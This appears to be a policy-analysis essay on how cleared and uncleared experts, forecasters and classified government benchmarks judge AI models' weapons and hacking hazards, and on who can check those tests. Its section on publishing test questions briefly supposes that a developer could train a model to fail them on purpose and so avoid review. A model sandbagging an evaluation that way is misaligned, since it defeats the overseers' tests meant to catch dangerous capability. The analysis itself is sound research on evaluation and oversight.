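These disputes are also unusual judgements, since they are famous because experts disagreed, while most of an evaluator's work is on answers that everybody would mark alike. In three of the four cases, politicians also wanted a particular verdict. Companies may put similar pressure on evaluators of AI models because they have money at stake, but that pressure would usually be towards finding the model safe.

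Katz and Singer ran into a version of this problem when they tested their method for weighing evidence. They tried it on Sverdlovsk, where they already knew the answer, and then on Sherlock Holmes stories and episodes of the television series *Law and Order*. The method succeeded every time, but a detective story, unlike a hard intelligence case, supplies all the clues needed to solve it. They admit that in more complex investigations they could not always complete every step, and that a researcher's bias could greatly affect the result.

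Four cases can refute a general rule. These show that insiders can underestimate a hazard even with access to the files, that outsiders do not always underestimate it, and that outsiders sometimes overestimate it because they do not know why insiders are calm.

### Showing danger and showing safety

A more promising rule is that public knowledge can support the claim that a model is dangerous, but never the claim that it is safe. An assessor can show danger by finding one way the model helps someone cause serious harm, whereas showing safety requires her to rule out every way, including any she has never heard of.

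DES fits the rule. Diffie and Hellman needed one workable attack to show that its key was too short, and they found one in public. No outsider in 1977 could have shown that its tables were sound, because that required ruling out techniques known only within IBM and the intelligence agencies.

An uncleared expert may judge a model's answer workable when the method it describes would fail. She has then shown only that the answer looks convincing to someone like her. The designers in the Livermore experiment had more confidence in their predicted yield than the laboratory's reviewers thought justified. When an uncleared physicist finds a nuclear weapon design dangerous, her finding means that she cannot see why it would not work. That may be enough to justify a precaution, but a company that reports it as proof of danger will sometimes be wrong.

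An uncleared expert's claim that a model is dangerous is much stronger if she can observe an outcome. In 1998, a machine ended the argument over whether the DES key was too short by finding a key. Similarly, if a model breaks into a well-built practice network or helps novices grow cells that they could not grow before, classified information cannot overturn that result, though the result applies only to what the test covered. Public knowledge can therefore establish danger only where somebody can run the relevant test, and otherwise it can only support suspicion.

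Uncleared experts can sometimes exclude a hazard without knowing every route to it. If a model's answer only repeats what a search engine returns, it gives an attacker almost no additional help, even if it contains a closely guarded secret that the experts don't recognize. Experts can also check whether the model helps with a step that every route requires. For example, it is public knowledge that a nuclear explosive requires fissile material. If a model gives no help with obtaining the material, and an attacker has almost no chance of obtaining it without that help, then help with the design adds little to the overall risk. This reasoning fails if there is a secret way around the step, so it is most reliable when basic physics makes the step necessary, and much less reliable when the step is only what everyone in the open literature has always done.

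Cleared specialists cannot prove safety either. According to a 1978 Senate committee summary, the NSA certified that DES was, to the best of its knowledge, free of mathematical weaknesses. In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published another technique, linear cryptanalysis, which the tables in DES resisted less well than they resisted the differential attack, though it needed too much data to be of much practical use. The specialists, like anyone else, could rule out only the attacks they knew, but they knew more attacks than outsiders did.

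### When the risk is small enough

A developer can release a model without proof of safety if the risk is low enough. How low it must be depends on the harm each type of mistake would cause.

Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions costs 50 times as much as restricting a harmless one. Call the cost of an unneeded restriction 1, and let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. Not restricting then has an expected cost of 50*p*. Restricting has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, because it is wasted only if the model was harmless. Restriction is the cheaper choice when:

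50*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/51, or about 2 per cent

If a missed hazard does 50 units of harm and an unneeded restriction does 1, a model with a 5 per cent chance of being hazardous does an expected 2.5 units of harm if left unrestricted and 0.95 if restricted. At 1 per cent, the figures are 0.5 and 0.99, so restricting the model does more harm than it prevents. The threshold for restricting is about 2 per cent, assuming that the restriction works perfectly. If it prevents only half of the expected harm, the threshold rises to 1/26, or nearly 4 per cent. If the restriction works perfectly but a missed hazard does 1,000 times as much harm as an unneeded restriction, the threshold falls to about 0.1 per cent.

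With a threshold this low, any honest doubt of more than 2 per cent justifies a restriction. It is harder to tell whether an uncleared panel can ever justify having no restriction.

The panel has to estimate both the chance that the model helps by a route the panel knows about and the chance that it helps by one the panel does not. Suppose that after testing the model the panel puts the first at 0.5 per cent. For the second, it might guess that a classified shortcut has a 10 per cent chance of existing and that, if one exists, the model has a 10 per cent chance of supplying it. That adds 1 per cent, for a total of about 1.5 per cent, just below the threshold. If the panel instead gives the shortcut a 30 per cent chance of existing, the total is about 3.5 per cent and the model needs a restriction.

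An uncleared panel can therefore get its estimate below 2 per cent, at least in theory. This will be easiest for radiological weapons and most ordinary cyberattacks, because few of the relevant facts are secret, and hardest for nuclear weapon design, where the panel knows for certain that classified shortcuts exist. The difficulty of getting fissile material brings the estimate back down, perhaps to well under 1 per cent for a lone attacker. But a nuclear explosion would be far more than 50 times as harmful as an unneeded filter. If it were 5,000 times as harmful, the threshold would be 0.02 per cent, and a panel working from public knowledge would probably struggle to defend an estimate that low.

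A panel's estimate of 1.5 per cent may be unreliable. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, forecasters overestimated the success rate of novices with AI by a factor of about five. If forecasters can also underestimate by that much, a panel would need an estimate as low as 0.4 per cent to be reasonably sure that the true figure was under 2 per cent.

A long track record of checked verdicts would help. If 2 per cent of a panel's "safe" verdicts were wrong, the panel would still have a good chance of getting 20 or 50 in a row right. That chance would fall below 5 per cent only with a run of 149. No panel, cleared or uncleared, has published a record anything like that for weapons, and for most weapons nobody can lawfully run the checks. Cyber evaluators could build one on practice networks, where they can find out within days whether a model they judged harmless breaks in.

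## Whether a larger pool makes up for missing secrets

A company could prefer forty uncleared experts to three cleared specialists even though the forty lack some secrets. Forty people cover more specialities, and a single attack plan may involve microbiology, engineering and smuggling. The company can recruit them sooner because they need no background investigation, and it can include foreign nationals. When they all judge the same answer, one expert's overestimate partly offsets another's underestimate, so the average should be closer to the truth than most of the individual scores.

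### The size of the two pools

The US government's latest public count of people with clearances appears to be for fiscal 2019. That year 4.2 million people were eligible to see classified information and 2.9 million of them had access, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Security Clearance* (2021). The Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported that the total had fallen from 5.1 million in 2013 to just over 4 million in 2016.

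The 2019 figures come from the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence prepared for Congress. The law that requires the report, 50 U.S.C. § 3104, calls for separate numbers for each clearance level and for employees and contractors. A weapons physicist and a security guard with the same clearance therefore count the same, and the total doesn't show how many people understand a particular hazard.

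Statistics on scientists have a similar problem. They usually sort people by occupation or field of study, so a virologist who works on potato diseases is counted the same as one who handles dangerous human viruses. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* mentions "a few hundred virologists from top virology programs", but that figure is informal and leaves out everyone trained elsewhere. Comparing it with the 4.2 million clearance holders would make the uncleared pool look misleadingly small, because the two numbers measure different things.

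In biology, chemistry and computer security, experts without clearances almost certainly outnumber those with them, because universities and private companies employ most of the specialists. That may not be true in nuclear weapon design, which people learn mainly inside weapons laboratories. The argument that a larger pool makes up for missing secrets is therefore weakest for nuclear weapons, where secrets matter most.

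### The wait for a clearance

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 paper by the Institute for Law & AI and two other research groups, reports that a Secret clearance takes several months on average. A Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information (intelligence kept under extra controls) takes at least six months and often a year or more. Interviews with the applicant's relatives, friends, neighbours and colleagues take up much of that time. If the government also has to hire the person, even its faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. These delays are too long for a company that wants to release a model next month.

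An interim clearance can save several months, but some agencies restrict the work of interim holders so heavily that the clearance is of little use. Agencies also disagree about past drug use. A specialist who changes agencies may wait weeks or months for the new one to accept a valid clearance.

The Institute for Law & AI and its co-authors recommend a reserve of experts who obtain clearances in advance and keep their ordinary jobs until the government calls them. Their paper is about AI specialists whom the government might need in a crisis, but toxicologists who grade a model's answers would go through the same background investigation. ARI's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* proposes a similar reserve and recommends that Congress establish it in law.

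A reserve would spare its members most of the wait, but they would still need a reason to see particular files, and it would not help foreign experts. The citizenship requirement excludes many people in AI, where immigrants make up a large share of the leading specialists in the United States, according to the Institute for Law & AI. But each extra member of an uncleared panel sees potentially dangerous answers and could leak them.

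### What averaging removes

How much a larger panel helps depends on how similar its members' mistakes are. Suppose each judge's error has two parts. One is a shared bias, *b*, which is the same for everybody in the group. The other is an individual error that averages zero over many cases and has variance *s*², so that *s* is its typical size. Let *r* be the correlation between any two judges' individual errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The average of *n* judges then has an expected squared error of:

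*b*² + *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Averaging does not reduce the bias, because if forty scores are all one mark too low, their average is also one mark too low. It does reduce the individual errors, but only in part. As *n* grows, (1 − *r*)/*n* approaches zero but *s*²*r* remains, because judges who read the same papers tend to be misled by them in the same cases.

In a bakery example with invented numbers, forty outside bakers and three bakery employees mark a model's answer out of 12. The outsiders do not know about the malt syrup, so on average they score such answers one mark too low (*b* = −1). The employees have no shared bias. Individual errors are typically two marks in both groups, but the employees' errors are more alike (*r* = 0.3, compared with 0.2 for the outsiders) because they all trained in the same kitchen.

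- Forty outside bakers: 1 + 4 × (0.2 + 0.8/40) = 1.88
- Three employees: 0 + 4 × (0.3 + 0.7/3) = 2.13

The outsiders win, although each of them is a worse judge than each of the employees. Other panel sizes give the following results.

| Panel | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| **1 outside baker** | 5.00 |
| **10 outside bakers** | 2.12 |
| **40 outside bakers** | 1.88 |
| **Unlimited outside bakers** | 1.80 |
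| **1 employee** | 4.00 |
| **3 employees** | 2.13 |
| **5 employees** | 1.76 |

Ten outside bakers match the three employees, and adding thirty more reduces the error by only 0.24. Five employees would do better than all the outside bakers in the world combined. Variety among the bakers matters more than adding to their number. If the forty came from such different traditions that *r* fell to 0.1, their error would fall to 1.49, but if they had all learned from the same cookbook and *r* rose to 0.4, it would be 2.66, which is worse than the three employees' error. A company that has ten uncleared experts and money for more should therefore probably look for people whose mistakes differ from those of the first ten.

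The result also depends on the outsiders' bias. If everything else stays the same, they lose once their bias exceeds about 1.12 marks in either direction, because 1.12² + 0.88 is about 2.13. The invented bias of 1 is close to that limit, and nobody knows the real bias for any weapon.

The bias is also unlikely to be the same in every case. Suppose one answer in three depends on a secret that makes every outsider score it three marks too low, and the other two involve no secret. The average bias is still −1, but the expected squared errors are now 0.88, 0.88 and 9.88, with a mean of 3.88. The outsiders would beat the employees on two of the answers but do much worse overall. Academic critics of DES were in this position, and adding more of them would not have helped with the tables unless one had rediscovered the secret technique.

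Squared error also treats a score two marks too low the same as one two marks too high, although a missed hazard usually does far more harm than an unneeded restriction. Suppose the correct total is 10 and the developer adds a filter at 8 or above. If the panels' errors follow a bell curve, the forty outsiders give a total below 8 about 14 per cent of the time, and the three employees only about 9 per cent. The outsiders would therefore let dangerous answers through more often, despite their smaller squared error. If their bias were one mark too high instead of too low, their squared error would still be 1.88, but they would almost never miss such an answer.

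The company can easily correct a known bias by adding the same amount to every score. But to measure the bias, somebody has to compare the panel's scores with those of cleared specialists on a sample of answers.

### Forecasters without access to secrets

Supporters of large uncleared panels often point to a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies funded from 2011 to 2015. Teams of outsiders, including the university-based Good Judgment Project, gave probabilities for political and economic events around the world. The project called its most accurate participants superforecasters. In November 2013 David Ignatius, a Washington Post columnist, reported that the top forecasters did about 30 per cent better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepted messages and other secret data. He attributed the finding to a participant in the project.

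Nobody has published the data behind that sentence. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, executives at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, say they do not know what Ignatius saw. The best-known study of the subject, led by the programme's manager, Seth Goldstein, used 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, and fewer than a fifth had closed when the column appeared.

Goldstein's study compared the project with the intelligence community's own prediction market, where analysts with clearances traded bets on the same events and the price of a bet served as a probability. The study used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Someone who gives 80 per cent to an event that then occurs scores 0.04, while someone who gives it 50 per cent scores 0.25. According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, the project's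 best method was 34.7 per cent more accurate than the analysts' market by this measure.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review from the research consultancy Arb, attributes much of the outsiders' advantage over the analysts to how each side combined its forecasts. The project's best method took the latest forecasts from a selection of participants, gave more weight to those with good records and relevant expertise, and then pushed the result towards 0 or 100 per cent. The analysts used only a market. When the outsiders used a market too, they did about as well as the analysts. The plain average of the outsiders' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market.

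Other research supports this explanation. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, participants had to state a probability each time they traded on a political event. These probabilities, suitably combined, were at least as accurate as the market's prices, and adding them to the prices gave significantly more accurate forecasts than the prices alone. The analysts might therefore have closed much of the gap by combining their forecasts differently, though nobody has run that comparison.

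The study's winning method drew on thousands of ordinary participants and a few dozen superforecasters, so the study also was not the comparison of superforecasters with analysts that people often claim it was. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler acknowledge that imprecise wording on their company's website added to this confusion. Goldstein's team picked the winning method after seeing how about twenty methods performed, which can make the winner look better than it is, but they replied that several others were within 2 per cent of it.

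Even so, the two markets did about equally well, although one group relied on newspapers and the other could also read secret reports. On these questions, either the secrets added little or the analysts did not use them well. In a comment on the Arb review, a co-author of a white paper on government forecasting suggests why the analysts may have used them badly. Experiments have found that people give information more weight when it is secret. Analysts may also have treated the market as a game and bet outside their speciality, so that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been predicting the price of the rouble. And a classified market has few traders, which makes its prices less reliable. This last point supports the case for a larger pool, since secrecy itself kept the analysts' pool small.

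A larger pool also has an advantage among people with clearances. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports, posted the same questions on the analysts' prediction market, and found the market significantly more accurate. But the reports used words rather than percentages, so five other analysts had to translate them into numbers after giving their own forecasts. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, objects that the translators' own views probably influenced the results. The accuracy of their personal forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of their translations. Five translators are too few for this to be conclusive, but the study may have measured their accuracy as much as that of the reports.

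### The danger of copying the winning method

It would be difficult and risky for a company to combine its experts' scores as the Good Judgment Project did. The project gave more weight to people who had forecast well, but almost nobody has a scored record of judging weapons. The project's final step, pushing the combined forecast towards 0 or 100 per cent, would be more hazardous to copy.

That push makes sense when people have different evidence. If two forecasters start at even odds and each finds a separate clue that raises the probability to 70 per cent, someone with both clues should put it at about 84 per cent. The plain average of their forecasts is still 70 per cent, so adjusting it upwards improves it.

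Now suppose two uncleared chemists each give a 10 per cent chance that a model's advice would work, because neither knows about a classified shortcut. The same calculation reduces their joint estimate to about 1 per cent. But they doubted the advice for the same reason, so the second chemist's opinion adds no information, and the adjustment makes their shared mistake worse. If the developer restricts models at anything above 2 per cent, it would release a model that it would have restricted on either chemist's estimate alone. Companies that use uncleared panels should probably avoid this adjustment unless they know that the panel members had different evidence.

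### Experts who were wrong together

A larger panel can also share a bias unrelated to secrets. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters about AI and epidemics. Of the experts, 59 per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work, and 78 per cent had a doctorate. The experts came from university laboratories, a biological engineering consortium, workshops and think tanks, so the panel had the variety that supporters of large pools recommend.

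The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3 per cent. That rose to 1.5 per cent assuming an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants thought no model would do so until after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025. The median forecast was off by more than five years, even though the pool included general forecasters.

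The participants also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4 per cent if there were also protection against attempts to trick the models and compulsory checks on people who order synthetic DNA. These figures are harder to check than the date, because an epidemic in 2028 would be weak evidence of whether its chance had been 0.3 or 1.5 per cent.

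Forecasters of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial made the opposite mistake and overestimated novices' success. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports 77 people's predictions of how many novices would complete the core tasks with help from AI. The median virologist said 40 per cent and the median superforecaster 16 per cent, with biosecurity experts in between. The actual figure was 5.2 per cent, so recruiting more people from any of the three groups, or mixing the groups in different proportions, would still have given an overestimate. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were furthest out, although there were only 17 of them and the differences between the groups could partly be chance.

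These results are consistent if experts underestimated how quickly models would improve at written tests and overestimated how much that improvement would help a beginner in the lab. A company therefore cannot measure an uncleared panel's bias once and apply the same correction everywhere, because the panel may estimate too low on one part of a judgement and too high on another.

Classified files would probably not have prevented either mistake, since a cleared virologist has no secret report on how fast the next model will improve. So the bakery example's assumption that insiders share no bias is too generous to them, at least for AI forecasts. If the three employees also had a bias of one mark, their error would be 3.13 instead of 2.13, and the outsiders would be much more accurate.

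After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the estimates moved closer together. Parry and colleagues think the forecasters agreed more both because of the results and because they had seen each other's forecasts. Only the results were new evidence about the world. When panel members agree because they have read each other's answers, *r* rises, and their average may be no more accurate than before.

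The first estimate in this survey, 0.3 per cent, is also hard to reconcile with the earlier study. By the time the survey began, o3 had already met the condition under which the earlier experts had put the risk at 1.5 per cent. The comparison is loose, because the two groups were different people and the later one used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. But either the earlier experts overstated how much such a test result would worry them, or the later group had not taken o3's result into account.

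Two groups can still disagree when each is large enough to average out most individual errors. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that in another forecasting tournament, superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than experts in biological risk did, except for natural diseases, on which the two groups nearly agreed. At least one group must be wrong about artificial diseases, and adding more members to that group would only make its average steadier.

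### From political forecasts to weapons

Political forecasts, unlike judgements about weapons, can soon be checked. Within months the tournament's organisers knew whether each event had happened, so they could score the participants and give more weight to the good ones. Even there, little evidence shows how forecasters compare with experts. technicalities and colleagues found only one study that compared a crowd of each, and in that unpublished study the forecasters were about 3 per cent ahead. In the best study they found, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. They suspect, with only 40 per cent confidence, that expertise matters more in complex technical subjects such as machine learning. The virologists' poor showing in the laboratory survey is some evidence against this.

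The secrets also differ in kind. An intercepted message may reveal what a minister intends, but he can still change his mind, and journalists may hear of the plan from someone else. Outsiders who collect many such fragments can reasonably hope to match an insider. A weapon test record, by contrast, shows how a device behaved. If an answer depends on that record, and no outsider has seen it or can calculate the result, adding more outsiders doesn't help because they have no fragments to combine. The tournament is therefore weak evidence of whether a large panel could check a weapon design.

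The forecasting evidence is more relevant to judging adversaries, whose behavior depends mostly on politics, money and motive. If forecasters relying on newspapers can predict what governments will do as well as analysts who have intercepts, secrecy may handicap uncleared experts less here than one would expect. Friedman and Zeckhauser complain in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the US intelligence community did not systematically check the accuracy of its estimates, so it is uncertain how much the intercepts help.

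The tournament could use only questions whose answers would become public, such as whether a government would fall by June. The answer to whether a small group is trying to grow a pathogen may stay secret. If an intelligence agency quietly stops the group, outsiders who said that no such group existed will go on believing they were right, and their forecasts will be scored as correct.

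## Classified tests and who can check them

Secrecy can also hide mistakes made inside government. A classified test can check a model's answers against weapons records that uncleared experts may not read, but the people who write the test can make errors, and few others are allowed to look for them. An undetected error may do more harm than ignorance, because officials who trust the test have no reason to allow for uncertainty.

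### How an error in a secret test survives

Suppose a classified benchmark has 100 hacking tasks, and the government restricts any model that completes at least 60. A fault in the scoring software rejects correct solutions to ten of the tasks. A model that can do 65 of the tasks will score 58 or 59 on average and will probably escape the restriction. The officials who receive the result see only a number slightly below the threshold.

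The chance that somebody finds the fault depends on how many people look. If each reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of noticing it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers does is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

Four cleared reviewers would find the fault about 34 per cent of the time, while forty reviewers would find it more than 98 per cent of the time. The forty would need no secret knowledge, because the fault is in ordinary software.

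Adding outside reviewers doesn't help if the error is in the secret itself. Suppose the bakery's employees write a test about their loaf. Any baker could notice a mistyped oven temperature, but even forty outsiders could not notice that the answer key gives the wrong syrup. Four employees might, unless they had all learned the recipe from the same faulty card. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the errors are in the method, such as bad software, weak statistics or a poorly chosen threshold, because many outsiders could find these if they were allowed to look.

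The group sizes in Gupta and colleagues' published study do not add up to the stated total. Any reader can notice this discrepancy, but only a handful of people could have done so if the study had been classified.

### The nuclear tests that Biden ordered

For a time, the US government had public orders to build classified tests of AI models for nuclear hazards, where secrets matter most. Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, gave the Energy Department, working mainly through the NNSA, 120 days to seek a way to test quickly and systematically whether AI models create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. The passage, quoted in a LessWrong post, *Memorandum on Advancing the United States’ Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, called for both classified and unclassified tests and allowed testers to use Restricted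 Data and secret information about threats. The department also had to build automated tests, a way for people to question models directly, and the technical and legal means of moving a company's model into government facilities.

The plan for two sets of tests, one classified and one unclassified, could have produced useful evidence. If staff had run both sets on the same models, they could have counted how often the unclassified tests missed a danger that the classified ones caught. The government could have published that count without revealing any questions.

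The instruction is no longer in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, rescinds and replaces Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the earlier document as outdated and a burden on AI adoption.

The public text of the new memorandum does not repeat the order for nuclear tests. It does require standard methods for testing AI in national security, and a plan for computing facilities that includes a test range. These provisions seem to be mainly about whether the government's own AI systems work reliably, not whether a commercial model would help someone build a bomb. A classified annex was due by early September. It may contain a new instruction on nuclear tests, but people without access to the annex cannot tell whether it does.

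The NNSA can still test models without the old instruction, as it has done with Anthropic's Claude. In its overview *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, Horizon, which places technical specialists in government, names the NNSA's three weapons laboratories as possible sites for classified evaluations.

### A classified test for hacking

Three days before the new memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which requires a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities. A model that does well enough becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers are then asked to give the government up to 30 days with the model before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

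The classified benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, the hazard that outsiders can study most easily, on practice networks. The public orders do not provide for a classified test of nuclear weapon design, where outsiders are at the greatest disadvantage. Horizon attributes the current division of work between agencies to recent models' effect on computer security, and expects other agencies to become involved if biology is next. The 30-day window would then have to change too, because Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks, whereas a model can attack a practice network within days.

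Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press). The Congressional Research Service warns that the process could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

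No law requires companies to take the test, but they may find it hard to refuse in practice. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users whom the government had approved, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. De Mooy describes a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's most advanced models under an export control order. She thinks developers have probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. If she is right, an error in the benchmark could delay a harmless model or allow the release of a dangerous one.

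The NSA develops the benchmark with other agencies, and its director then decides which models count as covered. NIST, the government's standards and measurement institute, is only consulted. Horizon notes that OpenAI and others want a civilian agency to do the evaluations instead.

One reason to prefer a civilian agency is that the NSA may want to use the models it tests. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to examine the models for offensive and defensive uses. An agency that breaks into foreign networks may judge a hacking model very well, but it may also have its own reasons for wanting the model released or held back. In the dispute over DES, outsiders could not tell whether officials who called the key safe were mistaken or wanted a weak key.

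The government finished the framework for these reviews by its 1 August deadline, according to a White House official. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes the framework as assessments of offensive capability. On 4 August, the White House declined to say whether it would publish the framework, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. De Mooy wrote the next day that the White House now intended to keep it secret. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still called for public criteria, so the government had probably not published the framework by then.

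### The civilian centre stops publishing

The government already had a civilian testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do.

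The May agreements allow testing in classified environments. Specialists from other parts of government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes. In principle, this gives a classified test more reviewers than one agency could supply. However, NIST's announcement does not list the members or explain what happens when they disagree.

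Until June the centre also published some of its assessments, including work on Chinese models, which other researchers could compare with their own tests. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, and the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites it.

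Members of both parties objected. In a letter on 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials to let the centre publish its research (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, to justify the halt by 1 September. He complained in particular that the centre would not publish its findings on how Chinese models manipulate content (Khanna, 2026, *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI*).

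The pause continued after the framework was complete. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, but NIST still lists new guidance from the centre on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. The halt seems to apply only to assessments of particular models. The original instruction is not public, so accounts of who gave it and why still depend on unnamed sources.

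The centre also has a new name, which its current NIST web page gives as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change probably results from a 29 September order, which Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) describes, telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now the two terms have the same legal meaning, so the new name does not change the kind of system the centre tests.

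Changes in its leadership matter more. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

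Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Both could be right, since a better-funded centre could run more tests and still be unable to publish an unwelcome result.

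### What the critics want published

The Federation of American Scientists objects mainly to the NSA's double role, because nobody outside the process has both the access and the expertise to catch a mistake. It also criticizes the government for publishing no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that NIST write these criteria in consultation with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian government networks.

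De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. She wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that make a model covered, the standard of evidence, and how the NSA's director reaches a decision. She also wants developers to get written reasons and a right of appeal. The public, in her view, should get yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, plus prompt notice of any restriction.

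Her precedent is export control. For decades the government has published thresholds for sensitive products, such as encryption key length or processor speed, while keeping its assessment methods secret. A manufacturer could tell from the published number whether the rules applied.

The comparison with encryption fits some parts of the process better than others. Anyone can count the bits in a key, but a model's hacking ability has no such unit, and its score depends on the tasks, the software tools it may use and the time allowed. The nearest public number is the amount of computation used in training. De Mooy herself calls this a screen, not a definition of risk, because later training can add dangerous abilities with little computation. Developers could use a published screen to see whether to expect a review, but it would not help anyone discover that the review had used a faulty test.

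### What publication could give away

Defenders of secrecy have two good arguments. First, a developer that has seen the test questions can train its model on them, so that a high score no longer shows general skill, or train it to fail them and avoid the review. Companies would have no reason to fail on purpose if they could freely decline to take part, but they may be tempted to if refusing brings pressure from the White House. Second, the questions can reveal secrets. If a task depends on a technique that only the NSA knows, publishing the task would teach everyone the technique and show foreign governments what the agency can do.

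These replies apply much more to some parts of a benchmark than to others. The real benchmark is secret, so the judgements in the table are about a typical cyber benchmark.

| Part of the process | What publication could give away | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions and answers** | A lot: training material for developers, and possibly secret techniques | Whether tasks work and answers are right, except where these depend on secrets |
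| **Scoring and statistics** | Little, if the description leaves out the tasks | Whether the method counts successes fairly and allows for chance |
| **Kinds of capability tested** | Something about the government's priorities | Whether the test omits an important kind of attack |
| **Threshold** | Little, unless developers can also estimate their scores | Whether the threshold suits the harm it is meant to prevent |
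| **Each model's score** | Which available models would be most useful to an attacker | Whether the scores agree with independent tests |
| **Number, length and outcome of reviews** | Almost nothing about the test | Whether officials meet deadlines and ever find a model dangerous |

De Mooy mostly asks for items in the lower-risk rows, so the reasons for keeping test questions secret mostly don't apply to her requests, though they do weigh against publishing every score. A notice that the government has restricted a model is fairly safe to publish, because attackers will find that model hard to get. But a high score for a model that anyone can already download would help attackers choose it.

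The government could also publish old questions after replacing them, as long as they contained no secret techniques. Outsiders would learn how often the old questions had been faulty, and developers could not use them to prepare for the current test. The new questions might have different faults, but if a fifth of the old ones were faulty, officials would have good reason to inspect their replacements.

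### Cleared outsiders

The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres, which work for government sponsors under long-term agreements, to check questions that have to stay secret. The Federation names four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings, suitable staff and contracts with the department, so the Federation considers the extra time and cost manageable.

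The centres would be largely independent of AI companies, because their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work and so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. This is an advantage over an auditor hired by a developer. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the voluntary accord six technology companies signed in September also provides for outside audits. Those auditors would examine the companies' controls, not the government's benchmark.

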